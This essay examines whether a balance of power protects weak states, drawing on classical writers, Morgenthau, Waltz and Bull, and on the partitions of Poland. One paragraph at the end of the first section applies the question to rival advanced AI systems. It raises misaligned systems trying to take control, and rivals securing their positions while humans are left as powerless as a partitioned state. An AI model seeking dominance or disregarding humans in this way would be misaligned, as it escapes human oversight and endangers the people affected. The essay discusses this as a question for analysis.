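# Whom a Balance of Power Protects: Great Powers, Small States, and Humans Among Rival AI Systems

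## What is a balance of power, and whom can it protect?

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no single actor can dominate all the others. The phrase is used mainly in the study of relations between states. Rulers of Milan and Florence pursued such a balance among the Italian city-states in the fifteenth century, and the diplomats who made peace at Utrecht in 1713 invoked it several times. British governments still used it to justify alliances and wars in the twentieth century.

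Much of the debate over the balance of power has been about whether it keeps the peace, which is a separate question from whom it protects. Taken literally, the definition rules out only a state that can impose its will on all the others. A strong state can still impose its will on a weak neighbour, and three or four strong states can do so at once without any of them coming close to dominating the rest. An older doctrine held that the balance protects the liberty of every state, while the best-known theorists of the twentieth century expected it to preserve the system of states and its great powers, at the expense of weak states if necessary.

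### The basic terms

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above the actors that could enforce rules on them. Anarchy in this sense can be quite orderly, although in everyday speech the word means disorder. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations condemned the attack and imposed economic sanctions, but it had no army to send, and by May 1936 Italian troops were in Addis Ababa. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the American think tank Defense Priorities, makes the usual argument that under anarchy no state can be sure what the others intend, so none can rely on their goodwill alone and each has to find its own means of defence. That is hard for a state with few means. McCallion adds that power is always unevenly spread, and that the strong may prey on a weak state that stands alone.

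A great power is a state strong enough that the others must take it into account when they calculate the balance. Delegates from all over Europe came to the Congress of Vienna in 1814, but Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia and, before long, defeated France settled the main territorial questions among themselves. Saxony, whose king was a prisoner of the allies, lost more than half its land to Prussia. It was close to being a bystander, a party that is affected by a balance but whose own strength does not count in it. Size is only a rough guide to whether a state is a great power or a bystander. McCallion counts nine states with nuclear weapons today and argues that each has been able to deter its rivals whatever the exact size of its arsenal, so a poor country with a few warheads may count for more in the balance than a rich one without them.

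A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set the terms for all the others. Napoleon nearly became one in Europe. By 1810 he had put relatives on the thrones of Spain, Naples and Westphalia and had ordered continental ports to shut out British trade, but he did not control Britain.

Other states can respond to a power like that in two opposite ways. Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening power. A state can balance by building up its own forces ("internal" balancing) or by finding allies ("external" balancing). The allies need not like each other. In the 1970s, the United States and communist China drew together against the Soviet Union. Bandwagoning means siding with the strong power instead. Bavaria joined Napoleon against Austria in 1805 and came out of the war a kingdom with more territory. It changed sides in October 1813, as a coalition was closing in on Napoleon.

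Scholars still disagree about which response is more common. McCallion says most of the American foreign policy establishment expects second-tier states to bandwagon, but he rejects that view. The answer may well depend on how weak the state is. A medium-sized power that joins a coalition can help it win. A very small state runs the same risk of punishment but hardly changes the outcome, so it has less reason to balance.

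A buffer state is a weaker state lying between two rival powers. In the 1890s Britain and Russia drew Afghanistan's north-eastern border so that a thin strip of Afghan land, the Wakhan corridor, separated their empires. Afghanistan had its own ruler throughout, but Britain controlled its foreign relations from 1879 to 1919. Whether that counts as protection depends on how much independence protection requires. The rivalry may also not fully explain the independence Afghanistan kept. McCallion stresses how willing Afghans have been to fight foreign rule, so that one great power after another found the country not worth the effort of holding. Anyone who credits a balance of power with a weak state's survival has to consider such explanations.

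### Three meanings of one phrase

People use "balance of power" to mean a policy, a state of affairs or an automatic tendency, often without noticing when they switch between them. Campbell and Burns complain in the encyclopedia article *Balance of Power* that the phrase has been more useful in polemic than in analysis, chiefly because it confuses how things are with how they ought to be. One definition they cite, from international law, does this by calling the balance a "just equilibrium" among states that should prevent any one of them from growing strong enough to enforce its will on the rest. The word "equilibrium" describes a distribution of power, while "just" and "should" recommend it.

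As a policy, the balance is something that a government sets out to create or preserve. Britain is the standard example. It repeatedly supported the weaker coalition in Europe, against Habsburg Spain, then against France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, then against Germany in both world wars. Theorists call a state in this role the "holder of the balance". McCallion describes Britain's reasons as defensive and self-interested, since a land power that dominated the continent might one day defeat the Royal Navy and cross the Channel. Smaller states on the continent could gain a good deal from this policy, but only because their independence happened to serve British security. If a British government judged that it did not in a particular case, it could leave them undefended without abandoning the policy.

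The same holds for buck-passing, where a state leaves others to do the balancing and steps in only if they fail. McCallion recommends a version of it for the United States today. It may be prudent for a country with an ocean on either side, but it means that help arrives late for a small country next door to the rising power.

As a state of affairs, a balance of power is a fact about who has how much power, and it can exist without anybody wanting it. Three states may each try to conquer the other two and, by failing, produce a balance. Some writers use the term for any distribution of power, however lopsided, and American advocates of primacy (the view that the United States should stay stronger than everyone else) speak of a "favourable balance" when they mean a large imbalance on their own side. The definition at the head of this section is narrower, since it requires that nobody be able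 to dominate all the others.

It is hard to judge whether that condition holds, because there is no single measure of power. Analysts add up armies, economies and populations, then adjust for distance, which weakens the force a state can use, and for resolve, which is how much of its strength a state will commit to the issue at stake. Competent observers can therefore disagree about whether a region is in balance.

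In its boldest sense, a balance of power is an automatic tendency. On this view, states under anarchy combine against any would-be hegemon because they want to survive, so balances form repeatedly whether or not any statesman believes in them. The main evidence is European. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, imperial Germany and Nazi Germany each sought dominance, and strong coalitions defeated them all. McCallion thinks this explains why anarchy has lasted, since nobody has managed to found a universal empire that would end it. The European pattern is real, though McCallion is arguing for American restraint and a record of failed bids for hegemony suits his case.

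Outside Europe the pattern is much weaker. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of coalitions and found that states often balanced against the leading power in Europe but did so far less in the global maritime system. When power at sea became more concentrated, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against the leading sea power, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson suggest that sea powers are less frightening because they care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Balancing has sometimes failed on land too. In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight co-authors collected eight such cases, including the rise of Assyria, the Roman conquest of the Hellenistic kingdoms, and the victory of Qin over the other Chinese states in the third century BC. They judged hegemony likely when a conqueror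 can govern the territory it takes, so that each conquest makes it stronger, and when no new powers enter the system from outside.

So the tendency generally holds, but only under certain conditions. Even at full strength, it prevents only lasting hegemony. It does not require the coalition to defend a small state whose loss would not bring hegemony any closer.

### Three things a balance might protect

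One thing a balance of power might protect is the system of several powers. System preservation means that a number of independent powers continue to exist, whichever ones they are. The system can be preserved despite heavy losses among its members. Austria-Hungary, a great power throughout its existence, broke up into smaller states in 1918, yet Europe remained a system of several powers.

A balance might also protect the great powers within the system. This is a stronger claim because it concerns particular members. Each strong state would keep its independence and rank, perhaps because the others would rather have it as a future ally than see a rival absorb it.

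The most generous claim is that a balance of power protects every party, including the weak. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued something like this about Europe between 1848 and 1914. In his view, no state was strong enough to absorb all the others, and the great powers' jealousy of one another preserved small states that could not have preserved themselves. The mechanism is plausible, since a great power that wants to annex a small neighbour has to consider what its rivals will do. But it did not protect every state even in those years. The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies was absorbed into Italy in 1861, and Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866.

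If a balance of power protects the independence of every state, it also protects the great powers and preserves the system, because several independent powers make a system. But preserving the system or protecting the great powers does not guarantee that every state keeps its independence, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are three strong states, A, B and C, each with a strength of 10, and a weak state, D, with a strength of 2. Suppose also, crudely, that a state can dominate the system once it is stronger than all the others combined. At the start, each strong state has 10 against the others' 22. If A absorbs D, it has 12 against 20, which is still too little to dominate. B and C may dislike the result, but they could easily lose more in a war to free D than the 2 units A has gained. If A's gain bothers them enough, the three strong states can instead agree to divide D equally.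 That would eliminate D but leave the three with 10⅔ each, as evenly matched as they were at the start.

A would become a hegemon by absorbing D only if D's strength exceeded 10, which would make D stronger than any of the great powers.

The arithmetic changes when A is already close to dominance. Suppose A has 17 units, B and C have 10 each, and D has 4. If A took D, it would have 21 against B and C's combined 20, so B and C have a pressing reason to keep A out. But they can do this without keeping D independent, by occupying it themselves and taking 2 units each. A would then have 17 against their combined 24, the same total that B, C and D had before.

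| What happens | A | B | C | D | Strongest state against all the rest | Hegemon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals and a weak state | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 against 22 | No |
| A absorbs D | 12 | 10 | 10 | gone | 12 against 20 | No |
| A, B and C divide D | 10⅔ | 10⅔ | 10⅔ | gone | 10⅔ against 21⅓ | No |
| A is much stronger | 17 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 17 against 24 | No |
| The stronger A absorbs D | 21 | 10 | 10 | gone | 21 against 20 | Yes |
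| B and C divide D to forestall A | 17 | 12 | 12 | gone | 17 against 24 | No |

In four of the six rows, either D no longer exists or a hegemon has appeared, but the balance is lost in only one of those four.

The power of real states can't be added up as simply as in this example, and some of what the example leaves out would help D. B and C may read the seizure of D as a sign of what A will do next. D may lie on B's border, and proximity increases fear. McCallion observes that NATO's eastern members tend to be more afraid of Russia than its western members are. D may fight hard enough that it isn't worth taking, or hold a treaty that its guarantors would be ashamed to break. Any of these could save D, but they are additions to the balance. One has to check for them case by case, because the fact that no state can dominate all the others does not ensure that any of them is present.

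People have begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Some expect a multipolar AI scenario, in which several advanced AI systems have comparable power and none dominates, and they hope that these systems would check one another. This check would matter most if some of the systems were misaligned, with goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend, because rivals might then stop any one of them from taking control of everything. It is unclear whether the check would also protect humans. Rival systems could prevent a hegemon and secure their own positions while people fared no better than D, unless humans kept enough power of their own to affect the balance or the systems had some other reason to show them restraint.

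## Did the classical doctrine promise protection to every state?

Most eighteenth-century writers on the balance of power did not promise protection to every state, though they often praised the balance as the guardian of the liberties of Europe. They agreed that no monarch should rule the whole continent, but differed over what a small state could expect when a neighbour attacked it without threatening to dominate Europe.

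### From Fénelon to Gentz

François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, wrote an early statement of the doctrine for his former pupil the Duke of Burgundy, a grandson of Louis XIV. The blog IR Folks from Times Past reprinted part of the 1720 English translation in *Against Universal Monarchy* (2013). Fénelon calls Christendom "a sort of general republic" whose members owe it to themselves and one another to oppose any member whose growth may destroy the balance. He doesn't rely on the good character of the strong, because an excellent prince might leave his neighbours alone but his successor probably would not. Fénelon argues that private people have no right to stop a neighbour growing rich, since magistrates will deal with him if he turns violent, but that states have no magistrates to protect them in this way.

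Fénelon thought this duty could override legal title. Even if Philip II of Spain had held a perfect claim to the English throne, Europe would have been right to keep him off it, because England's sea power, added to his other dominions, would have let him subdue everyone else. Fénelon also held that a league could fight only a defensive war against a "real and pressing" danger, and that it must not destroy the power it had united to restrain.

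Whether a small victim gets help under these rules depends on whether its loss would upset the balance. Fénelon promised small states protection because he thought the loss of any state would upset it. He wrote that neighbouring states hold each other up like the stones of an arch, and if one stone comes out, the whole arch falls.

In the third book of *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defined the balance as an arrangement in which no state is able "absolutely to predominate and prescribe laws to the others", in the wording the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* printed in 1860. Like the modern definition, this does not rule out a state that bullies its neighbours. Vattel was also stricter than Fénelon about law. Neighbours could not attack a state just because it had grown by marriage or inheritance. They could step in only if it had already shown a disposition to encroach.

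Vattel had reason to think about victims, because he served Saxony, which Prussia invaded at the start of the Seven Years' War. According to the historians Stapelbroek and Trampus, his book spread in the 1770s and 1780s chiefly as a guide to reforming small states' trade and their relations with other powers.

David Hume did not promise small states protection. In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), he mostly argues that the ancient Greeks practised balancing and that Rome's neighbours fatally neglected it. He writes that the kings of Numidia, Pergamon and Bithynia were "forging their own chains" by helping Rome to victory. Hume admired Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage during a revolt of its mercenaries because he thought Syracuse would be safe only while Carthage survived.

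Hume complained that Britain in his own day defended its allies too eagerly. He thought an agreement between Maria Theresa of Austria and Prussia would have brought peace at once, but she had refused terms because she was sure of British support. Prussia had seized Silesia from her in 1740, so the agreement Hume wanted would have let Prussia keep at least part of what it had taken.

Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian-born publicist who wrote against Napoleon, came closest of the four to a general guarantee. His *Fragmente aus der neusten Geschichte des politischen Gleichgewichts in Europa* (1806), translated as *Fragments upon the Balance of Power*, defended a system that Napoleon had all but destroyed. Under a balance, he wrote, no state can injure "the independence or essential rights of another" without meeting effective resistance from somewhere and so endangering itself. "Another" includes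 even the weakest state. But Gentz promised only that an aggressor would meet resistance, which could still fail to protect the victim.

Gentz added conditions for such a system to last. No state must be strong enough to coerce all the others combined. Any state that breaks the rules must be weak enough for a majority of the others to coerce it, and preferably for one of them to do so alone. If a state unlawfully seeks enough power to defy a union of its neighbours, the others should treat it as a common enemy. Gentz was thinking of a single offender, but if three strong states agree to rob a fourth, the offenders are the majority.

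The *Britannica*'s contributor later made the most generous promise, writing that the system's ultimate aim was "to secure every state in the full possession and enjoyment of all its rights". The encyclopedia was still printing those words in 1860, 65 years after Poland had ceased to exist as a state.

### Why fight for someone else's independence?

The reasoning behind these versions goes roughly like this:

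1. States have no judge or police above them, so each must expect a much stronger neighbour to use its strength against it sooner or later.
2. A conqueror gains the land, taxes and soldiers of the state it conquers, and success encourages it to try again.
3. Each conquest therefore brings the conqueror closer to a strength that nobody can resist.
4. Resisting early and with allies costs less than resisting late and alone.
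5. So every state has an interest in resisting the conquest of any other, however small or distant.
6. A would-be conqueror who knows this will leave even the weakest state alone.

Francis Bacon had already mocked those who ignore the fourth step, saying they were counting on "Polyphemus's courtesy, to be the last that shall be eaten up".

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth does not follow from them. Suppose *p* is how much letting a conquest stand raises the chance of a later hegemon, *L* is what a neighbour would lose under that hegemon, and *c* is what it would lose by fighting now. On self-interest alone, fighting makes sense only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If states really are stones in an arch, *p* is always large. For the conquest of a very small state, *p* may be close to zero, while *c* still includes the losses of a war. Fénelon's own rule that a league needs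 a real and pressing danger would exclude many such cases.

Even when the danger is real, each neighbour would rather another state resisted it. The *Britannica*'s contributor thought this reasonable for Britain, which, as an island, could sometimes let more exposed nations "bear the first expense of resistance".

The argument fails more completely when the conquest is shared, because its third step assumes that the conqueror keeps everything. If its rivals take equal portions, as A, B and C did with the weak state D, *p* falls almost to zero and each rival also gains territory. None of them then has a selfish reason to fight for the victim. Gentz knew the old sneer that the weak have always taken orders from the strong, and that it makes no difference to them whether one ruler gives the orders or twenty. He thought there was no point arguing with people who believed this, though the people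 of a state divided among three neighbours might still find some truth in it.

### The Edinburgh Review on weak states

In January 1803 the *Edinburgh Review*, a British quarterly, published a long, unsigned book review defending the balance of power. An index to scientific material in nineteenth-century periodicals attributes it to Henry Brougham, a Scottish lawyer who later became Lord Chancellor. Brougham called the eighteenth century the proudest era in human history, partly because its statesmen had developed rules of conduct that prevented "the absorption of weak states into the bodies of devouring neighbours". He wrote this eight years after Poland's neighbours had divided the last of its territory among themselves. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the twentieth century, quoted the article on page 160 of the 1948 edition of *Politics Among Nations*.

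Brougham defended the balance of power against the example of Poland in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He said the partition broke the rules, because the statesmen who let it happen "had for a while forgotten their most sacred principles". He also argued that the rules had worked. Without its neighbours' jealousy, Russia would have taken all of Poland and threatened everyone else, whereas Austria and Prussia had taken shares and could now hold Russia back. On this second account, the balance worked as intended even though Poland was destroyed.

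He went further and called the result "a fair division of the country" that had brought the Poles peace and regular government. Yet elsewhere in the article he considered whether Britain and Austria could respond to a French conquest of part of Spain by taking an equal amount of territory in Holland, Denmark or Spain itself, and he rejected that as "both dangerous and unjust". He thought Poland was different because it was so badly governed that almost any change would improve it, but a great power could make the same claim about most countries it wanted.

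Brougham wrote that states oppose the conquest of a third country "because we shall be ourselves affected by its consequences", and not to redress the injury. He also saw that a conquest can sometimes improve the balance. He thought Prussia's seizure of Silesia may have been useful because a stronger Prussia could check Austria and shelter the smaller German princes. This reasoning gives a statesman grounds for letting some victims lose. Although Brougham credited the system with saving weak states, he expected France to absorb the Dutch Republic before long, and Napoleon annexed Holland in 1810.

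### Critics of the doctrine

Some contemporaries rejected the doctrine entirely. In 1758 the German political economist Johann von Justi called the European balance a chimera. He argued that a state's real strength depends on how well it is governed, which nobody can measure from outside.

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1793 that permanent peace through a European balance was "a pure illusion". He compared it to a house in Swift, built in such perfect balance that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. Kant was attacking the claim that a balance keeps the peace, but his comparison also bears on Fénelon's arch, because one small change could bring down either structure. Fénelon concluded from this fragility that every state in the balance needed protection, whereas Kant concluded that states should not rely on a balance for peace.

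In 1836 the British manufacturer and free-trader Richard Cobden reviewed the published definitions of the balance of power, including Vattel's and Gentz's, and concluded that it was an "undescribed, indescribable, incomprehensible nothing". IR Folks from Times Past quotes the phrase but argues that it goes too far, because the idea can support a decent international order as well as a cynical one. Cobden was right that people used the term loosely, but his criticism is weak against Vattel, whose definition at least is clear.

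Sofka (2001) makes a more damaging historical case in *The eighteenth century international system*, arguing that the great powers of that century wanted primacy and that any balance was an accident. All of them tried at some point after 1713 to overturn the existing settlement. In the Seven Years' War, Austria wanted to dismember Prussia, not merely to get Silesia back. People in London and Paris derided the peace of 1748, which returned most wartime conquests, and French and British forces were soon skirmishing in the Ohio Valley.

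In Sofka's view, a lack of money held these governments back. They paid their soldiers but could not properly tax their nobles and clergy. Even Britain, which was unusually good at raising funds, spent an average of 67 per cent of its budget on the military during its wars with France between 1689 and 1793, according to figures he cites from the historian Nancy Koehn. After the Revolution, France reformed its taxes and conscripted a mass army, which allowed Napoleon to attempt what earlier rulers could not afford.

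If Sofka is right, many small states were safe because their neighbours could not afford longer wars, and they could expect to lose that safety once a state found a way to pay for such wars. France's annexations of Geneva in 1798 and Genoa in 1805 fit this timing.

Sofka's evidence about motives weakens the doctrine less than he supposes. Fénelon assumed that every nation would try to prevail over its neighbours, and he wanted a balance for that reason. A shortage of money is also hard to separate from the balance, because wars were expensive partly because other states fought back. In Sofka's own account, rivals restrained Catherine II of Russia, who accepted a share of Poland instead of control over all of it because she feared a break with Austria and Prussia while she was fighting the Ottomans.

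### The best case for it

The *Britannica*'s contributor pointed to the survival of small states, claiming that for nearly three centuries before 1772 no European state of any size lost its independence to outside violence. This claim is too strong. Philip II took Portugal in 1580, although it broke free in 1640, and the republic of Siena surrendered to Spanish and Florentine forces in 1555 and never regained its independence.

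Still, dozens of tiny states in Germany, Italy and Switzerland survived for generations beside neighbours that could have crushed them. In 1803 the lawyer James Mackintosh recalled how calmly Geneva had prospered while Louis XIV's armies marched past on their way to Italy. Fear of a wider war may explain some of this, but it is probably not the only reason, since Geneva also had alliances with Bern and Zurich.

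A better argument is that statesmen can't tell in advance which conquests are harmless. In the terms used above, they have to guess *p*, and they may guess low because they want to avoid fighting. With a firm rule of resisting every conquest, they would waste some effort, but they wouldn't have to guess, and conquerors would know what to expect. Gentz moved towards this position. He had once written indulgently about the partition of Poland, but in the *Fragments* he condemned it as contrary to the balance and as the start of its ruin.

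Such a rule works only if states follow it even when a particular war is not in their interest, and none of these writers had a way to make them do so. Brougham described a Europe in which every other state would put its full resources behind any victim, but he admitted that this was the system "carried to its full extent" and that Europe was still moving towards it.

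## What do Morgenthau, Waltz and Bull say the balance preserves?

Twentieth-century theorists promised weak states less than Fénelon or Gentz had, but they disagreed about what a balance of power preserves. Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz were realists, who explain international politics mainly by the pursuit of power or security. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau wrote that a balance ought to keep every member of the system in existence, but found that it often hadn't. Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that balances keep forming regardless of what happens to any particular state. Hedley Bull belonged to the English School, whose members think that states can form a society even with no government over them. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that a balance preserves a society of states with common rules, and that the great powers may sacrifice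 a weak member to maintain the balance.

### Morgenthau: a weak state between two rivals

Morgenthau took the idea of equilibrium from fields such as biology and economics and held that an equilibrium should both keep the whole stable and keep all its parts in existence. Stability alone would not be enough, because one part could achieve it by destroying the others. By that standard, a balance of power that loses a member has partly failed, even if relations among the survivors are steady.

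Morgenthau promises much less for real small states. In what he calls the pattern of competition, two powers confront each other over a third state. Suppose A wants to control C, and B wants to leave things as they are. A cannot take C as long as B can match the strength A would need to do it. A and B get some security, and C keeps its independence. Morgenthau's example is Iran, over which Britain and Russia competed for about a century.

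C's safety here depends very little on C itself. Morgenthau calls its independence "a mere function" of the power relations between A and B. C is in immediate danger if A pulls decisively ahead, and safer if B pulls ahead. If A gives up conquest, or permanently turns its ambitions towards another state, D, C is permanently safe, though in the second case D is presumably in danger.

Let *a* and *b* be the strength that A and B can bring to bear over C. On Morgenthau's account, C stays independent as long as *b* is at least as large as *a*, and C's own strength, *c*, makes no difference. But if C fights on B's side, the condition becomes *b* + *c* ≥ *a*. If A has 10 units of strength and B has 9, a C with only 2 can stay independent by joining B. "Mere" is therefore too strong when the rivals are close in strength and C is able to fight. It is about right for a very small state, or for any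 state whose rivals are far apart in strength.

Morgenthau also assumes that B will still want to leave C alone after B has won. Korea was in C's position in the 1890s, between China and Japan. Japan went to war with China in 1894 in the name of Korean independence and made China recognise that independence in the peace treaty. Ten years later Japan defeated Russia, its remaining rival for control of Korea. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

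The rivals may also stop competing. Morgenthau quotes Edmund Burke, who wrote in 1791 about the small German states between the king of Prussia and the Habsburg emperor. Burke thought German liberties were safe as long as the two rulers were at odds. If they ever decided they would gain more from "a division of spoil" than from keeping each other from taking any, those liberties would be "no more".

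Morgenthau presents this as the clearest recognition of what the balance does for weak nations, but half of it is a warning that weakens his formula. If A and B agree to share C, C loses its independence even though neither *a* nor *b* has changed. C's independence therefore depends on its neighbours' hostility to each other as well as their relative strength. In 1907, for example, Britain and Russia, both by then more worried about Germany, divided Iran into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral area between them, without consulting its government. The case of the Germans Burke was writing about is slightly different because, although Prussia and Austria both took shares when more than a hundred small German territories disappeared in 1803, France had the largest say in the terms.

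According to Morgenthau, small states have always owed their independence to a balance of power, to a protector strong enough to keep others out, or to being unattractive to conquerors. He credits the balance with preserving Belgium and the Balkan countries until the Second World War. He says Portugal and the small states of Central and South America had protectors, while Switzerland and Spain did not attract conquerors.

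This list is useful, partly because it shows how much a balance does not explain. A small state with a dominant protector owes its independence to an imbalance. Some of the examples are doubtful. Germany, for instance, occupied nearly all of Belgium from 1914 to 1918. Morgenthau also leaves out self-defence. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union in 1940 but kept its independence, in large part because its army had made it so hard to conquer. If Finland counts as "unattractive" because it fought, the word covers every reason a conqueror might have for leaving a country alone, and no case could count against the list.

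Morgenthau thinks the balance of power stopped any one state from ruling Europe, but only through almost continuous war between 1648 and 1815. The two long periods of stability he identifies, beginning in 1648 and 1815, both followed the wholesale elimination of small states. So he credits the balance with preserving the state system, though he had set it a higher standard, and he attributes much of even that success to moral standards that European rulers shared.

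### Waltz: balances without guarantees

Waltz argues that balance-of-power politics requires only two conditions, anarchy and units that wish to survive. States that neglect their defences tend to suffer, so others imitate the states that have done well and look for allies against those that threaten them. Balances form as an unintended result. Waltz expects a new balance to form after a disruption, but he does not say how soon, and he does not claim that any balance will last.

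Waltz accused Morgenthau of turning "a possible effect into a necessary cause" by treating the balance as a set of rules that govern how states behave. The political scientist Richard Little, in *Metaphors, myths and models*, considers this an inaccurate account of Morgenthau. Whether the balance is a rule or a by-product still matters to a weak state. If governments believe in a rule of balancing, the victim of an attack can appeal to it and shame those who ignore it, which it can't do if the balance is only a by-product of states' efforts to survive.

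Waltz's second condition, that units wish to survive, is an assumption about what states want. He does not predict that any given state will survive, and he even allows that some states may prefer other goals, such as merging with a neighbour.

Waltz built his theory around the great powers. He thought that basing a theory of international politics on Malaysia and Costa Rica would be as ridiculous as basing a theory of oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, on the minor firms. His theory also applies to relations among smaller states, but only so far as the great powers leave them alone. Focusing on the great powers is a sensible way to study why they balance, but someone who wants to know whether Costa Rica will survive needs a different theory.

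His definition of stability has a similar effect. For Waltz, a system is stable as long as it remains anarchic and the number of its principal powers does not change significantly. In the invented system of three equal powers and a weak state, D, the three could divide D among themselves and the system would still be stable by this definition, though Morgenthau would have to call the outcome a partial failure.

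Waltz comes closest to offering lesser states some protection when he discusses alliances. He argues that secondary states that are free to choose will join the weaker coalition, because the stronger one threatens them and the weaker one appreciates them more. They are also safer there, provided the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. This gives a medium-sized state some bargaining power, but it does much less for a state with hostile troops on its border, which is hardly free to choose. Waltz also observes that weak states have little margin for error and a mistimed move can be fatal, while strong states can get away with being inattentive.

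Waltz also says that the death rate among states is remarkably low compared with that of business firms. He asks which are more likely to be around in a hundred years, states such as the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Uganda, or companies such as Ford and IBM. He bets on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years after the book came out, while Ford and IBM are still in business, but one counterexample does not refute a claim about averages.

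A few states can still be in great danger when the average risk is low. Suppose that in a system of 100 states, five lie between rival powers and each face a 2 per cent risk of extinction every year, while the other 95 face none. The average risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, yet each of the five has a chance of about 13 per cent of surviving the century, since 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.13. Waltz's remark would be true of this system despite the danger to the five. He uses it to show that states last long enough to serve as the basic units of a theory, and the average is good enough for that purpose.

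### Bull: general and local balances

In his chapter on *The Balance of Power and International Order*, Bull adopts Vattel's definition and asks what such a balance contributes to order. His answer differs from Waltz's partly because he thinks statesmen can maintain the balance on purpose. Andrew Hurrell, in a foreword to the 2002 edition of *The Anarchical Society*, describes Bull's balance as a conscious, continuing practice whose participants argue over its ground rules. Bull thinks it is one of five institutions that hold the society of states together, along with international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers.

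Bull separates a general balance, across the whole system, from local balances in particular regions. The general balance has prevented any state from turning the system into a universal empire by conquest. Local balances have kept the strongest power in a region from absorbing or dominating the other states there. Both kinds have also allowed the other institutions of international order to work. International law, for example, would do little to restrain a state strong enough to break it without fearing how others would respond.

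Bull's point about local balances is the most specific help any of the three theorists offers a weak state. If a small country's neighbours check one another, it may be safe whatever happens between Washington and Moscow. But Bull thought the general balance comes first when it conflicts with a local one, so a great power may let a useful regional partner do as it likes. In December 1975 Indonesia invaded East Timor, which had declared independence nine days before. The day before the invasion, President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had told President Suharto that they would not press him on the matter. They valued Indonesia as an anti-communist partner, and East Timor could contribute nothing to the balance against the Soviet Union.

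A balance that great powers maintain by agreement is not necessarily kinder to the weak than one that arises from their hostility. In *Metaphors, myths and models*, Little calls the first kind associational and the second adversarial. A pair of scales represents the adversarial balance, and Fénelon's arch, in which every stone supports the rest, represents the associational one. But when diplomats from Utrecht onwards spoke of a "just equilibrium", they meant something that the major powers had agreed on. Small states can benefit from such agreement if it includes a promise to leave them alone. It can also make them easier to rob, as with Burke's two princes, who were dangerous to Germany only if they got on, because powers that trust one another enough to consult about a settlement can also consult about how to divide what they take.

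Inequality may be essential to Bull's version of the balance. Little (2006), in *The Balance of Power and Great Power Management*, argues that Bull's institutions depend on one another more than Bull admitted. On his reading, a balance will not emerge or persist without great powers whose special position is an institution. If Little is right, the balance that protects small states from a universal empire also requires them to accept that a few large states have a special say over their affairs.

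### The partitions of Poland

All three theorists have to explain the disappearance of Poland. The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was large but weak, since a single member could block any act of its parliament, and in 1730 Russia, Prussia and Austria had secretly agreed to keep its laws unchanged. When Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed the other two, Frederick II of Prussia promoted a partition of Poland to restore the balance in eastern Europe. In 1772 the three powers took about 30 per cent of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795, after a failed Polish uprising. Morgenthau thought that Poland had been destroyed by the principle of compensation, under which each power must gain when another does. He counted this as a failure, because the balance's chief claim to respect was that it preserved the independence of states.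 Waltz's theory is consistent with the outcome, since the great powers and the anarchy among them remained, but no one could have used it in 1770 to predict whether Poland would survive. Bull rejected Gentz's view that the partition was contrary to the balance. He thought that Gentz had idealised the doctrine and that the partition applied it, at least to the local balance in eastern Europe, though he recognised that the three powers had gained relative to Britain and France. His reading fits the 1772 partition well but the later ones less well, because by then Prussia was at war with revolutionary France, and the struggle over Poland drew troops and attention away from that war. Prussia made peace with France in April 1795, six months before the final partition treaty, so the prospect of Polish territory probably helped to weaken the coalition against the one state that was about to make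 a bid for hegemony.

### Must the sacrificed state accept it?

Bull defines order as a pattern of relations that sustains the basic goals of social life, such as limits on violence, the keeping of promises and secure possession. Among the goals of order between states, he ranks preserving the society of states first, above the independence of any particular state. He says this ranking reflects the influence of the great powers, which regard themselves as the society's custodians.

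Bull distinguishes several kinds of justice. People can demand it for individuals, as human rights, or for the world as a whole. States demand it for themselves when they claim equal rights of sovereignty, and Bull cites Vattel's remark that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant is. He claims that the institutions of a society of states violate even this last kind, which should be the easiest for such a society to provide, and that they do so when working properly. International law condemns aggression but accepts the results once the aggressor has won. The great powers keep order in their own neighbourhoods by dominating the states there, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe and the United States in the Caribbean. The United Nations Charter provides for collective action against aggressors, but not against a great power. Bull did not think better drafting would fix this, because a law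 that refused to recognise anything achieved by force would be unable to play any role at all.

Bull defends order because every kind of justice depends on it, but he does not conclude that order must always come before justice. Where the great powers agree that a change is just, they can often make it without endangering order, as when Britain suppressed the slave trade with the authority of the Congress of Vienna. The hard cases are those where the great powers do not agree.

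Only the states that survive will get the justice that order later makes possible, so a state seems to have no reason to accept its own destruction for the sake of that justice.

We could answer this by asking what states would choose if they did not know their own size or position. Suppose a weak state had a 20 per cent chance of absorption under a balance of power and a 60 per cent chance if one state became a hegemon. Any state might then accept the balance. But real governments know their countries' size and position. For a state whose neighbours are already planning its partition, the chance of absorption is close to 100 per cent, and it never agreed to that risk. The comparison also omits the arrangement a weak state would like best, a balance among great powers that do not divide their neighbours. Bull could fairly ask who would enforce that restraint, but the difficulty of enforcing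 it does not give the state being divided a reason to accept the balance.

Bull's remarks suggest a better answer. He thought that if the strong are going to expand at the expense of the weak, it is better for international order that they do so without fighting one another. The weak state's people may benefit too, because such a war could well be fought on their land. A state can disappear while most of its inhabitants live on, and Bull thought that order among states mattered in the end because of what it does for human beings. At least some people in the sacrificed state would then have a reason to accept its loss, but only if a great war really was the likely alternative and the new rulers were tolerable, and neither is certain.

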